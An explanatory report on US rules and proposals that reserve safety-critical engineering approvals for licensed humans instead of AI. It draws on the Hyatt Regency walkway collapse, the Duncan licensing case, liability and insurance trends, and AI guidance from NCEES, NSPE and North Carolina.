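# Reserving safety-critical engineering decisions for humans rather than AI

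## What does it mean to reserve a safety decision for a human?

A reserved function is a decision or act that a rule allows only a human to perform, usually a qualified and named one. Engineering has long had such rules. In the United States, a licensed engineer, whom a public board has authorised to practise and can discipline, takes responsibility for structural drawings, and a public officer issues the permit that lets construction begin. Newer rules and proposals let an AI system assist with safety-critical engineering but not approve a structural design, declare a building compliant with life-safety codes, certify a product or plant, or make an irreversible physical change.

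Approval here means letting a design, building, product or action go ahead, as distinct from drafting, calculating or recommending. AI already does a fair amount of that other work. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* cites a 2026 industry survey with 951 responses in which 61 percent of construction firms reported using AI or investing more in it, up from 44 percent a year before. In the same survey, 20 percent applied it to design and preconstruction work.

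### One apartment building, from concept to occupation

Suppose a developer wants to replace an old warehouse in Seattle with a six-storey apartment building. The city's *2021 Seattle Building Code* lists each party's duties. It will stay in force until at least May 2027, the earliest date for the next edition according to *Seattle Code Adoption*, a page from the city's construction department (SDCI).

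The developer hires an architect and a structural engineer, both with Washington licences. The engineer's office does the calculations, mostly by computer. SGH and Donovan Hatem's *Seven Questions on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that engineers already use analysis software to size beams, and that the result still counts as engineering. Under the Seattle code, the structural engineer must design the primary structure and set the loads, deflection limits and other criteria for secondary parts such as wood trusses, prefabricated stairs and post-tensioned floors. Suppliers often design those parts later, and the structural engineer checks that their designs fit the rest of the building.

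Before the city issues a permit, the architect and the engineer each seal every sheet within their qualifications. The seal is the stamp and signature by which a licensed professional takes responsibility for a document. However, the city may let people without a licence prepare the drawings for a detached house, or for a light-frame building worth less than $75,000.

The next step is plan review, in which a plans examiner checks the submitted drawings and calculations against the building code. The examiner must require corrections wherever, to the best of the examiner's knowledge, the documents do not conform. The decision belongs to the building official, the public officer with legal authority to approve plans, issue permits and allow occupation. In Seattle, the building official heads a large department and delegates most of the work. In a small town, one person may do all of it, according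 to the Washington Association of Building Officials' *What Is a Building Official*. Seattle's official has 120 days to approve the application, attach conditions or deny it, not counting time the applicant spends on corrections. The official may issue the permit only after finding that the work conforms to the code.

During construction, a field inspector compares the work with the approved drawings. The inspector can accept minor changes on the spot if they do not reduce the building's strength or its fire and life safety. Larger changes go back to the building official. Under the usual American wording, nobody may occupy the building until the official issues a certificate of occupancy. South Prairie Municipal Code's *Section 111* takes this wording from the International Building Code, the model that most US jurisdictions adapt.

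So a building needs at least two approvals before it is built and another before tenants can move in. The official who can stop the project bears little responsibility if it fails, while the engineer bears a great deal but cannot let it go ahead alone. The Seattle code disclaims any city liability for permits and inspections and makes the owner responsible for compliance. WABO (2020) adds that court cases treat the design professional as ultimately responsible for code compliance, through the contract with the owner.

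### Four kinds of decision

The same project contains an example of each kind of decision that this subject concerns.

In **structural design approval**, the engineer seals the foundation and framing sheets, and the official then issues the permit. The judgement is whether the building will withstand the loads it will meet.

**Life-safety compliance** means meeting the code requirements that protect occupants, such as those for exits, fire resistance, alarms and sprinklers. The plans examiner makes a life-safety decision when judging whether two stairways are enough for the number of people on the fifth floor. This kind of decision depends more on reading and applying the code than structural design does, though drawings and code text both leave room for judgement.

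**Certification** is a formal statement by an authorised body or person that a product, plant or system meets a safety standard. A laboratory certifies the fire-alarm panel long before anyone designs the apartment building, and the same certificate covers every panel of that model. Individuals also certify. *Equipment Design Certification Plan Stamping*, an ethics case from the National Society of Professional Engineers, concerns an engineer who had followed the progress of an equipment design and knew who had done each part. The society's reviewers found that reasonable questions still remained about who was responsible for the design.

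**Irreversible physical action** is a change to the physical world that nobody can undo before it causes harm, or that can be undone only at a cost comparable to the harm. Demolishing the warehouse is an example, and Seattle requires a permit for it. The other three kinds of decision are statements, which a person can usually withdraw until someone acts on them. Seattle's official may require errors in drawings to be corrected even after approving them, but a correction can't undo the demolition of the wrong wall.

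Physical actions need one more distinction, because many machines already act without human approval. A valve that closes a gas line when it senses an earthquake takes a protective action, which is an automatic action that moves a system towards a safe state. Requiring a person to approve the closure first would defeat the valve's purpose. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on such a control or protection system working when needed. The valve and its controller are operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment in plants, grids and buildings.

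### Five ways to divide the work

"Keep a human in charge" can describe quite different arrangements. The table sorts them by what happens when the human does nothing, using the apartment building's permit as an example.

| Arrangement | How the permit would work | If no human acts |
|---|---|---|
| AI barred altogether | Staff review the plans without AI tools | No permit |
| AI drafts and a human decides | AI lists possible violations; the official issues or refuses the permit | No permit |
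| AI decides unless a human objects | AI announces a permit that takes effect on a set day | The permit takes effect |
| AI decides and a human audits later | AI issues permits at once; staff examine a sample each month | The permit is already in force |
| AI acts alone | AI issues permits and nobody looks | The permit is already in force |

A ban on AI "independently" approving something separates the second row from the third. Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026) describes a health-care bill, passed by California lawmakers in 2026, that would stop clinics from letting AI independently perform functions that legally require a licensed professional. A similar rule for building permits would let AI read every sheet and recommend a permit, but the recommendation could not become a permit just because the official was away.

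Building departments already treat an official's silence as a yes in some cases and not in others, which makes silence a good test of whether a decision is reserved for a human. If Seattle fails to tell an applicant within 28 days whether an application is complete, the application counts as complete. The code sets no such default for the permit itself, which an official must act to grant. California has gone further for restaurant interiors. A bill analysis from the California Legislature describes a 2025 law, AB 671, that lets qualified professionals certify their own plans for this work, and the plans are approved by default if the local department does not act on them within 20 days. A human professional vouches for those plans, but if an AI system were the certifier, the same clause would produce "AI decides unless a human objects".

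Infrastructure bills show how easily a power to override an automated decision can be confused with a duty to approve it. California's SB 1011 would have required utilities to give qualified staff the power to override an automated system's outcomes, and would also have required human review and approval in certain circumstances, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026). With only a power to override, the machine's decision stands until someone steps in, whereas a duty to approve means it has no effect until someone agrees. LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) records that the bill moved to the inactive file in May 2026 at its sponsor's request. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the Assembly had held up an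 earlier bill by the same senator. The text of that bill on LegiPlex called for a human to "review and approve any plan or action" from an AI before execution, but exempted existing systems critical to state infrastructure where the resulting pause would destabilise them, apparently because its drafters recognised that stopping is not always the safe default.

The silence test is limited because it covers only the form of an arrangement. An official who clicks "approve" on four hundred AI recommendations in one morning has acted each time, so the arrangement still counts as "AI drafts and a human decides", though in substance it may be closer to the AI deciding. Nominal approval is a human sign-off given without the time, information, skill or authority needed to refuse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking or to miss what the machine missed,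 can produce much the same result even in someone who has all four. A second review also helps little if it repeats the first. An independent check is a review whose errors do not come from the same assumptions, data or tools as the work under review, so rerunning the designer's own model does not qualify.

### Responsible charge

American licensing law has long used responsible charge to decide when an engineer's signature is more than a formality. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the US licensing boards, defines responsible charge in its *Model Law* (2023) as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. The Model Law is a template for legislatures and has no legal force of its own.

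NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022) turns the phrase into four conditions, all of which the engineer must meet and document:

- The client asks the engineer, or the engineer's firm, for the work directly.
- The engineer supervises the preparation of the documents and has input before they are complete.
- The engineer reviews the final versions.
- The engineer has the authority to make any necessary changes to them, and does so.

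Careful review satisfies only the third of these. Under NSPE's position statement, the engineer in responsible charge takes part from conception to completion, and reviewing drawings that others have prepared, without involvement in the design, does not meet the definition. NSPE's reason is that the engineer, or people under the engineer's direction and control, must make the engineering decisions, and an engineer who only reviews finished drawings arrives after those decisions have been made.

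Suppose the apartment building has shops at street level, so the columns above rest on one deep beam. The finished sheet shows the beam's size and reinforcement, but it may not show that the designer guessed at the soil, or that the developer added a roof garden after someone had fixed the loads. A reviewer can check the beam against the loads on the sheet and find it adequate, but someone who was there when the designer chose those loads can much more easily tell whether they are right.

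The Model Rules apply the same principle when one engineer takes over from another. The successor must redo all the professional services, including calculations and code research, and build a complete design file. The successor may keep only non-professional work, such as drafting. This division was easy to apply when drafting meant drawing lines, but an AI tool that produces a framing plan also chooses spans and member sizes. Its output therefore looks more like the professional work that the successor would have to redo.

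State laws vary more than the templates and are sometimes looser. According to NSPE's *BER Case 20-02*, the society's ethics board once allowed an engineer to seal plans they had checked but not personally prepared, to avoid imposing an impossible standard. The case says the position statement "goes further". Utah's provision, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets an engineer seal another licensed professional's plans after a thorough review and any necessary corrections. It would not cover plans prepared by an AI system, which is not a licensed person. North Carolina is closer to NSPE's position. Training slides from the state's transportation department, NCDOT (2026), list the engineer's authority to change or reject work throughout its development and ability to answer questions about the engineering decisions.

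On the stricter reading, an engineer can fairly claim responsible charge if she sets the loads and constraints for an AI design tool, rejects some of its options and alters the one she keeps, but not if she receives a complete set of drawings from a developer's software, however closely she reads them. A building official, by contrast, is meant to check plans after they are drawn, and that review benefits from the official's independence from the design. A rule that requires only "human approval" leaves unclear whether the human must help shape the design or check it independently.

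### What the rule is meant to buy

Professional bodies have mostly favoured human judgement. NCEES's 2025 position statement, which appears in the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), calls AI "a tool to assist, not replace, professional judgment", and the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE, 2024) takes the same position. The central dispute is over what the public gets in return for the cost and delay of reserving decisions for humans. One answer is safety, because the human catches errors that the AI would have let through. This is a claim about error rates, so it could be true of beams but not of stair widths, and could stop being true over time. Another answer is accountability, meaning that a named person must answer for the decision and can lose their licence over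 it. This could hold even if the human never caught an error, but it is narrower than it sounds, since California's definition of responsible charge, in California Public Law's *CA Bus and Prof Code Section 6703*, expressly excludes financial liability. Defenders of reserved functions generally hope for both, and expect the threat of discipline to improve the checking. Critics suspect that the rule may deliver neither if the approver cannot realistically refuse and is blamed for a decision that the AI had in effect already made.

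## Why does engineering law require a named person to approve?

Luna (2020), in *Catalysts for Regulation and Licensure in Engineering in the United States*, traces the first American engineering licence law to Wyoming in 1907. The law was a response to bad paperwork from people with no engineering background, who had been filing large numbers of mining permits. The state engineer who championed it later reported a change in the quality of the maps and plans that applicants sent in.

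Disasters then sped up licensing in some states. The St. Francis Dam in California failed in March 1928, killing an estimated 400 people, and the state responded by creating a registration board for civil engineers. In March 1937 a gas explosion at a school in New London, Texas, killed nearly 300 students and teachers. The public believed poor engineering was at least partly to blame, according to *Texas. Board of Professional Engineers*, an entry in the archival database SNAC. Within the year Texas had a law that entrusted engineering "only to those persons duly licensed", according to the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' own history. Forty states already had such laws by then, so the explosion explains how quickly Texas acted better than it explains the idea of licensing.

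After the explosion, Texas passed a second law requiring gas companies to add a strong-smelling chemical so that people would notice leaks. That law addressed one hazard, while licensing was meant to prevent accidents of any kind by relying on a qualified person with something to lose. The licensing requirement never covered all engineering, and in 1965 Texas exempted employees of private industry after companies complained that it was too restrictive.

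Many current rules still require a licensed engineer. The federal workplace rule on excavations requires a registered professional engineer to design the sloping or shoring for any excavation deeper than 20 feet, and a written site-specific design must identify the engineer who approved it. The Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Design of Fire Suppression Systems* requires a professional engineer to design and seal those systems, or to supervise the work personally. Rules like these exclude AI approvers without mentioning AI, because boards license only people.

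### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), which counted 113 dead, called it the most devastating structural collapse in US history.

The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. Each rested on steel cross-beams, and steel rods held up the ends of the beams, with a nut and washer under each end. In the original design, six continuous rods ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beams and down to the second-floor beams. The fabricator, Havens Steel, had trouble making this and proposed two sets of shorter rods, one from the roof to the fourth-floor beams and the other from the fourth-floor beams to the second-floor beams.

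A free-body diagram shows what this changed by isolating one end of a fourth-floor beam and listing the vertical forces on it. In the diagram, P is the load that one walkway puts on one rod.

- **One continuous rod:** The beam end carries P from its own floor. The load from the second floor goes straight up the rod, which passes through a hole in the fourth-floor beam without resting on it. The nut under the beam therefore has to push up with a force of P.
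- **Two separate rods:** The lower rod now hangs from the fourth-floor beam and pulls down on it with P. The beam end also still carries P from its own floor, so the nut has to push up with 2P.

The change is like two people hanging from a rope, first with both holding the rope, then with the lower person holding the upper one's ankles. At first, each person's grip supports only their own weight, but after the change, the upper person's grip must support both. The top of the rope carries two people either way. Likewise, the rod at the roof carries 2P in both designs, which may be part of why the change looked harmless.

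Under the loads in the Kansas City code, P was 20.3 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force). The code implied a safety factor of at least 1.67, so the connection should have been able to hold 33.9 kips in the original design and 68 kips after the change. To measure its actual strength, federal engineers built copies of the connection and loaded them until they failed, then tested pieces of the wreckage.

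| Load or strength of one connection, in kips | One continuous rod | Two rods, as built |
|---|---|---|
| Design load on the fourth-floor beam end | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Minimum strength expected under the code | 33.9 | 68 |
| Average strength, estimated from tests | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Highest estimated load that evening | 11.5 | 21.4 |

The walkways had been close to failing even when empty, because their own weight accounted for 18.9 of the 21.4 kips on the most heavily loaded connection. The people on them, no more than 63 by the investigators' estimate, added only 2.5 kips.

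The original design also broke the code, with only about 60 percent of the expected strength, although it would have held that evening. Somebody had drawn a connection that was too weak, and somebody had then agreed to double its load.

### A connection that nobody designed

Judge Smith's opinion in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) described how this happened. The drawings bore the seal of Jack Gillum, president of the structural engineering firm GCE. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, did the work under him. Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design the connection. However, the drawings showed what looked like a finished detail and left out the loads Havens would have needed, so Havens assumed the engineers had already designed it.

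When Havens proposed the second set of rods, Duncan approved the change and assured the architect that it was sound, without doing the necessary calculations. When a GCE technician checking the fabricator's detailed drawings also asked about the change, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept." The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped those drawings.

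GCE had one more chance to find the problem when the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship. The owner paid GCE extra to recheck the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to personally check every connection in the hotel. GCE checked only the roof steel, then reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

### *Duncan v. Missouri Board*

The state licensing board filed its complaint in February 1984. A state commission heard evidence for 27 days and wrote a 442-page decision. The board then revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate. In 1988 the appeals court upheld all three revocations but struck out one misconduct finding against Gillum, about the atrium recheck, because the board had not charged him with it.

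The engineers' main defence was that structural engineers customarily left steel connections to fabricators, so the fault lay with Havens. The court accepted that an engineer could have a fabricator do this work but held that the engineer's responsibility for it was non-delegable. Under Missouri law, an engineer who sealed any of the plans was responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a signed statement disclaiming particular documents, and Gillum had attached none. The statute exempted fabricators' employees from licensing, but Smith found it "inconceivable" that the legislature had meant to relieve licensed engineers of responsibility for engineering decisions that unlicensed people made.

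This reasoning applies quite directly to AI. An AI design tool is in much the same position as Havens, the fabricator, which had staff who could design such connections but was not accountable to the licensing board. Under the court's reading, an engineer who sealed the tool's output would be responsible for it, and could not use the whole profession's trust in the tool as a defense. But the court also said that the legislature could let engineers rely on fabricators if it thought that wise, and a legislature could presumably do the same for software.

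The court also held that the engineers could be disciplined whether or not anything collapsed, because they had breached their duty once the defective design went into the building. So in principle, a board can act on a bad approval before anyone is hurt.

Even engineers continued to disagree about how much Gillum was to blame. ASCE (2007) reports that the society's conduct committee recommended expelling Gillum, whose seal was on the drawings. The board instead found him "vicariously responsible" but not grossly negligent, and suspended his membership for three years.

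### The accountability argument

Defenders of personal approval can draw an argument from cases like this one. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. People who use a building can't check its structure, so someone has to decide for them whether it is safe enough.
2. Whoever decides will be under pressure to say yes, because the client is paying and delay is expensive.
3. A licensed engineer who approves a bad design can lose her licence, owe damages, and have to explain herself under oath.
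4. Because she knows this in advance, she has a reason to check the design and, if necessary, to refuse it.
5. An AI system has no licence, money or career to lose, so it has no such reason.
6. A person should therefore give the approval.

Kassabian and Lim (2024), an engineer and a lawyer, argue that an AI is not a person, so it can't take on professional responsibility or make the legally recognised statement that work was done under its direct supervision.

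The Hyatt case hardly supports step 4. Duncan and Gillum approved the walkways more than once, even though their licences, their firm and their reputations were at stake. But the case doesn't refute the claim either, because we can't tell from a single disaster how many bad designs the threat of discipline has stopped. Whether human reviewers find errors at all is a separate question.

The case better supports a different benefit, that everyone knows in advance who is responsible for the design. The connection failed because the engineer and the fabricator each thought the other had designed it. If the sealing engineer is responsible for everything she has not disclaimed in writing, she has to find out who is designing what. AI tools can create the same misunderstanding, since an engineer may assume that the software has checked a connection while the software's supplier assumes that she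 will check it.

Step 5 may not hold for an AI system. Engineers need a reason to reject substandard designs partly because they want the client's next job, which tempts them to approve. An AI need not have that motive. If its developers can make it reject every design that falls short of the code, it doesn't need to fear punishment. Whether they can depends on how well the system performs, so accountability alone can't settle the question.

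Step 6 also goes beyond what the earlier steps establish. GCE was a company, and the board revoked its certificate. A legislature could in principle license a company to run an approval system and revoke the licence if the system approved bad designs. Missouri instead required each company to assign responsibility for its engineering to a licensed individual. The accountability argument shows that a party that can be punished should be responsible for each approval, but a further argument is needed to show that this party must be an individual who makes every decision.

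### Blame without control

Gillum told the commission that he could not accept responsibility for what the fabricator's employees drew because he had no authority over them. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more general argument of this kind about machines that learn. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they could predict and control what it would do. If a machine keeps learning while in use, neither can do so, and it seems unfair to blame either. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. Society must then give up such machines or accept some harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

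The gap seems fairly narrow for structural drawings. A drawing doesn't change while the engineer checks it, and she can refuse to seal it. She may not know how the AI chose a beam size, but she can still calculate whether the beam is strong enough. Much the same is true of a plan that shows exits and sprinklers. The gap is wider where an AI controls equipment and acts faster than its supervisor can follow, or where there is too much to read. Kassabian and Lim give the example of gigabytes of output that people can't realistically check, and suggest that AI could do some of the checking and point people to the parts that need attention.

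The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has described a related problem, the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can end up taking the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to take over in confusing conditions.

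Engineers who approve AI work could end up in this position. Kassabian and Lim expect software companies to disclaim all liability in their terms of use, which leaves the user to verify everything. For *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), the ACEC Research Institute interviewed 21 people from engineering firms, clients, technology vendors, insurers, law and licensing bodies. They widely agreed that responsibility stays with the engineer and the firm. The interviewees were few and hand-picked, so the study can't show how common this view is, and the vendors among them benefit from it.

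Duncan was not in a moral crumple zone, because he could have done the calculation and rejected the second set of rods. An engineer who receives forty AI-generated sheets on Friday afternoon and has to seal them by Monday can also refuse in principle, but has much less control in practice. Elish's objection is therefore strongest against nominal approval. Giving the approver enough time, information and authority can address it, as can moving the liability to whoever controls the system.

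### Strict liability as an alternative

Moving liability away from the engineer would probably mean replacing negligence with strict liability, which applies even to someone who did nothing wrong. A person who claims an engineer was negligent must show that the engineer was at fault (American Council of Engineering Companies [ACEC], 2014). The law does not usually require perfect work from design professionals, as NSPE points out, so a person hurt by a careful engineer's mistake may recover nothing from that engineer.

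If an AI's supplier or operator were strictly liable, an injured person could recover damages without working out who had been careless. The company best able to improve the system would have a financial reason to do so. Strict liability also answers many of Matthias's and Elish's concerns, because the company would have to pay whether or not anyone could have predicted the error, and no individual would have to absorb the blame. It would suit systems that make many decisions where errors cause modest losses, since a company can treat those errors as a running cost and work to reduce them.

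A promise to pay compensation works less well for rare disasters. The money comes only after the collapse, and a small software company might be unable to pay for 114 deaths. It might also have closed by the time a defect shows up, decades after construction. Nor does the promise by itself put anyone in a position to stop a bad design.

Insurance could deal with some of this. An insurer can pay large claims, and can charge careless operators more or refuse to cover them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how firms might adopt safer practices to get lower premiums, and those practices might then become industry standards. This only works if insurers will price AI risk, and CSIS warned that they seemed ready to exclude some or all uses of AI instead.

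### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Insurers had begun to pull back from covering AI risk in general business insurance. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026. These let an insurer exclude bodily injury and property damage that result from the output of generative AI, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Umbrella and excess liability challenges in the era of autonomous tech* (2026). Until then, the law firm Fenwick notes, ordinary policies had dealt with AI only by implication. S&P Global reported in February 2026 that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI claims. Some insurers saw an opportunity, and a company called Testudo was keen to underwrite AI risk early.

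Insurance exclusions for AI may be hard to apply. The National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* predicts disputes over Berkley's so-called absolute exclusion, because most of the brokers, risk managers, claims handlers and judges involved can't tell what happened inside an AI system.

Design errors usually come under professional liability insurance, a separate kind of policy that had changed much less. NSPE's *Looking Ahead for 2026 Professional Liability Trends* (2025) describes a survey of these insurers by three professional bodies. Most underwriters were not yet using AI as a criterion, but they had started to ask firms how they supervise and review AI-assisted work. The insurers expected a licensed professional to verify that work in the same way as an intern's. The broker Lockton, in *Architects & engineers professional liability (A&E)*, described stable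 terms in 2026 and closer scrutiny of firms' controls on AI.

Insurers were nonetheless uneasy about AI. The broker Ames & Gough surveys the main insurers of architects and engineers each year, and Insurance Journal's *Inflation, Rising Claim Costs, Riskier Business Reasons Cited for Rate Increases* (2025) lists AI among the new exposures that worried the 17 in that year's survey. In 2026, 80 percent of 15 insurers saw design firms' adoption of AI as a potential disruptor, according to Araullo's *Most A&E liability insurers plan rate hikes in 2026* (2026), and the same share said structural engineering had the most severe claims. More of them, 93 percent, worried about litigation funding and "social inflation", the rise in claim costs beyond ordinary inflation, according to Risk & Insurance's *A&E Professional Liability Market Faces Reckoning as Claim Severity Soars* (2026). Most of the insurers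 planned to raise rates, but generally by no more than 5 percent.

Professional liability insurers were covering licensed engineers who use AI, and they asked how well those engineers supervise it. A company that wanted its AI to approve designs alone would need quite a different policy, and insurers would have little claims history to use in pricing it.

The same concern with professional care may eventually push engineers towards AI. Participants in the ACEC Research Institute study thought that firms might one day have to explain why they had not used an AI-assisted review. Kassabian and Lim go further and ask when not using AI will become unethical or illegal, reasoning that people must use a technology once it is demonstrably better than most humans at the job. An engineer could then face discipline for approving a design without an AI check, even though the decision to approve was still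 hers.

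## What do engineering regulators and lawmakers say about AI approval?

American licensing boards and engineering societies have published a good deal about AI since 2024, but hardly any of it is law. Engineers must still follow the older rule that they may seal only work over which they had responsible charge. The newer texts apply that rule to AI.

### The national statements

NCEES adopted Position Statement 6.10 on AI in 2025. Under the statement, licensed professionals must independently check AI outputs before anyone relies on them, and must not use AI to work outside their own competence. Results should be verifiable, with a record of the methods, data and assumptions behind them. NCEES did not define an independent check, so an engineer could read the phrase as allowing a check by a second AI model trained on much the same data. NCEES can't bind anyone itself, so it also urged state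 boards to write their own guidelines or rules.

In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees and explained in a letter that Idaho had not adopted it into law or rule. The board had noticed that AI was producing more plans and technical analyses nationally, and it expected more guidance or regulation. Until then, an Idaho engineer breaks no rule by ignoring the statement, though the board could presumably still discipline her for sealing work she did not control.

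NCEES can influence binding law more directly by changing its templates, which states often copy. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) included a new definition of the seal as a mark representing that "the professional is in responsible control of the sealed document". Like the older rules on seals, the definition excludes AI without mentioning it.

ASCE, a membership society, argues in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that civil engineers should keep responsibility for planning, design, construction, operations and maintenance because AI cannot be held accountable. In the opinion of NSPE, also a membership society, anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as a licensed engineer.

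### The engineer who let AI draft the plans

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), a case considered by NSPE's ethics board, concerns "Engineer A", an environmental engineer whose mentor had retired, leaving nobody to review drafts. A client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant and also plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A used AI for both.

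Engineer A checked the report's key facts against journal articles, searched for copied phrasing and adjusted some of the text. The ethics board thought this kept the report under Engineer A's direction and control, much as if an intern had written the first draft. But it faulted Engineer A for putting the client's private information into an open AI tool without permission and for leaving out technical citations.

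The plans got only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required. The ethics board concluded that using the AI drafting tool was acceptable but sealing its output without responsible charge was not.

The ethics board's reasoning is in some tension with NSPE's own definition of responsible charge, which the board quoted and under which reviewing finished documents is not enough. Engineer A gathered the material for the report, wrote a few prompts and then carefully reviewed the result, and the board accepted that. Its comparison with an intern may explain why. An engineer who gives an intern a problem sets the guidelines and constraints first, then challenges the answer and accepts it only once she understands it, which takes more involvement than proofreading but less than doing the work herself.

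The ethics board found that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, although it favoured disclosure where AI does a substantial part of the work. The board's opinion has no direct effect on anyone's licence.

### North Carolina's reproducibility test

North Carolina has gone further than the national bodies. In July 2025 the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, which build on a binding state rule that forbids licensees to seal work that was not done under their responsible charge. The board added that a licensee who uses AI must "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". This test is guidance rather than law, but an engineer facing discipline would be unwise to treat it as optional.

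The test is easy to pass for a single beam. Suppose a steel beam in the Seattle apartment building spans 30 feet. It carries a permanent load of 0.6 kips per foot, and people and furniture add 0.8. An AI tool proposes a W18×35, a standard section about 18 inches deep. If the floor stops the beam from twisting sideways, the engineer can check the proposal in four steps:

1. **Load.** She multiplies each load by the safety factor in the code: 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2.0 kips per foot.
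2. **Bending.** For a beam with a simple support at each end, the greatest bending moment is wL²/8, where w is the load per foot and L the span. That gives 2.0 × 30² ÷ 8 = 225 kip-feet.
3. **Strength.** The section can resist 0.9 × 50 × 66.5 = 2,993 kip-inches, or 249 kip-feet. Here 50 is the strength of the steel in kips per square inch and 66.5 is a property of the section's shape, which she looks up. The beam is strong enough.
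4. **Sag.** Under the 0.8 kips per foot from people and furniture, the standard formula gives a sag of 0.99 inches. The usual limit is the span divided by 360, which is 1 inch, so the beam just passes.

This takes a few minutes with a calculator. The engineer also learns that the beam is closer to its limit on sag than on strength, which she would not learn from the AI's answer alone. She would then know what to worry about if the developer later turned the flat above into a gym.

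If the tool optimises the whole frame, it might analyse 5,000 combinations of beam and column sizes and return the lightest one that meets the code. Even at one frame a day, an engineer working by hand would need about 20 years of working days to repeat the search. No engineer could therefore meet the requirement if "reproducing the output" means repeating the search.

It could instead mean confirming that the chosen frame is adequate. That would be long but ordinary work, because she can ignore the 4,999 frames the tool rejected. She couldn't confirm that the frame is the lightest possible, but safety doesn't depend on that. The board doesn't make clear which meaning it intended. It wants licensees to be able to understand, replicate and "if necessary" reproduce AI results, but doesn't explain how replicating differs from reproducing.

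Checking only the final frame has a weakness, though. An optimiser removes spare material wherever the code allows, leaving many members close to their limits, with little slack to absorb a mistake in the assumed loads. The engineer therefore has to be especially careful about the loads and constraints she gives the tool. The guidelines address this fairly well by directing licensees to use only data they have verified as accurate and complete.

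Much ordinary engineering software would fail this kind of test if the engineer had to work unaided. A finite element program divides a structure into thousands of small pieces and calculates how they deform together. Engineers have relied on such programs for decades, and nobody could redo a large model by hand. North Carolina's wording allows these programs because the engineer only has to be able to do the work without an *AI* program, so she can run the same model in another finite element package.

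The definition of AI therefore matters, but the guidelines don't include one. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) defines AI software as a program capable of complex tasks such as learning, decision making and problem solving. A finite element program arguably solves problems, so a state that combined the Texas definition with the North Carolina test might unintentionally include it.

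There are better reasons to treat the two kinds of software differently. A finite element program follows published equations and normally gives the same answer for the same model, and engineers can test it on problems with known solutions. They can also check its results quickly, for example by confirming that the forces at the foundations add up to the total load. A generative AI tool may return two different frames for the same request, so one good result is weaker evidence that the next will be good.

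The most workable reading is probably that the test concerns the engineer more than the output. She must be able to do the work herself, whether or not she redoes it each time. This fits the board's advice that licensees should not use AI on projects where they lack established competence. Under this reading, an engineer who can design a steel frame may use AI to find a lighter one, but an engineer who has designed only drains may not use AI to design the frame. The drawback is that even a tool that never made a mistake would be off limits to anyone who couldn't do the job without it.

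Albee, a vice president at the engineering firm Stantec, wants regulators to define the critical components that need human verification and explanation. Albee's *In Engineering, an AI Regulation Scalpel Is Better Than a Broad-Ban Sword* argues that AI loses much of its usefulness if humans have to double-check every calculation. One of NCEES's 2026 motions could help with such a definition. It would define "significant structures", whose failure would seriously endanger life, for states that want to restrict who may design them. The definition includes occupied buildings of four storeys or more, so the Seattle apartment building would qualify.

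Choosing which components within a building to reserve for human approval is harder. The rod connection at the Hyatt Regency would have belonged on any list of safety-critical components, but the people involved didn't treat it as something that still needed designing.

### Architects, Canada and the United Kingdom

The National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), the architects' counterpart of NCEES, has been more reluctant to restrict AI. In June 2024 it held a workshop for 150 licensing board members, who disagreed about how regulators should engage with the technology. Building Enclosure's *NCARB’s Issues Statement on the Use of AI in Architecture* reprints the statement that followed, in which NCARB says that regulators should not limit technology that helps architects protect the public, and that there is no precedent for enforcing limits on the use of a tool. NCARB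 also says that any rule on AI should keep the architect in "responsible control", the architects' version of responsible charge.

NCARB also planned to reassess whether its definition of responsible control suits AI, and whether architects should have to declare their use of it. The subject was still under discussion in February 2026, when the California Architects Board (2026) had an NCARB update on its agenda. The update listed AI as a topic alongside three draft resolutions with titles about other matters. AIA, the architects' main professional society, is more enthusiastic. *Artificial Intelligence and the Architectural Profession* (2026), which it published, encourages members to explore AI as a "powerful tool".

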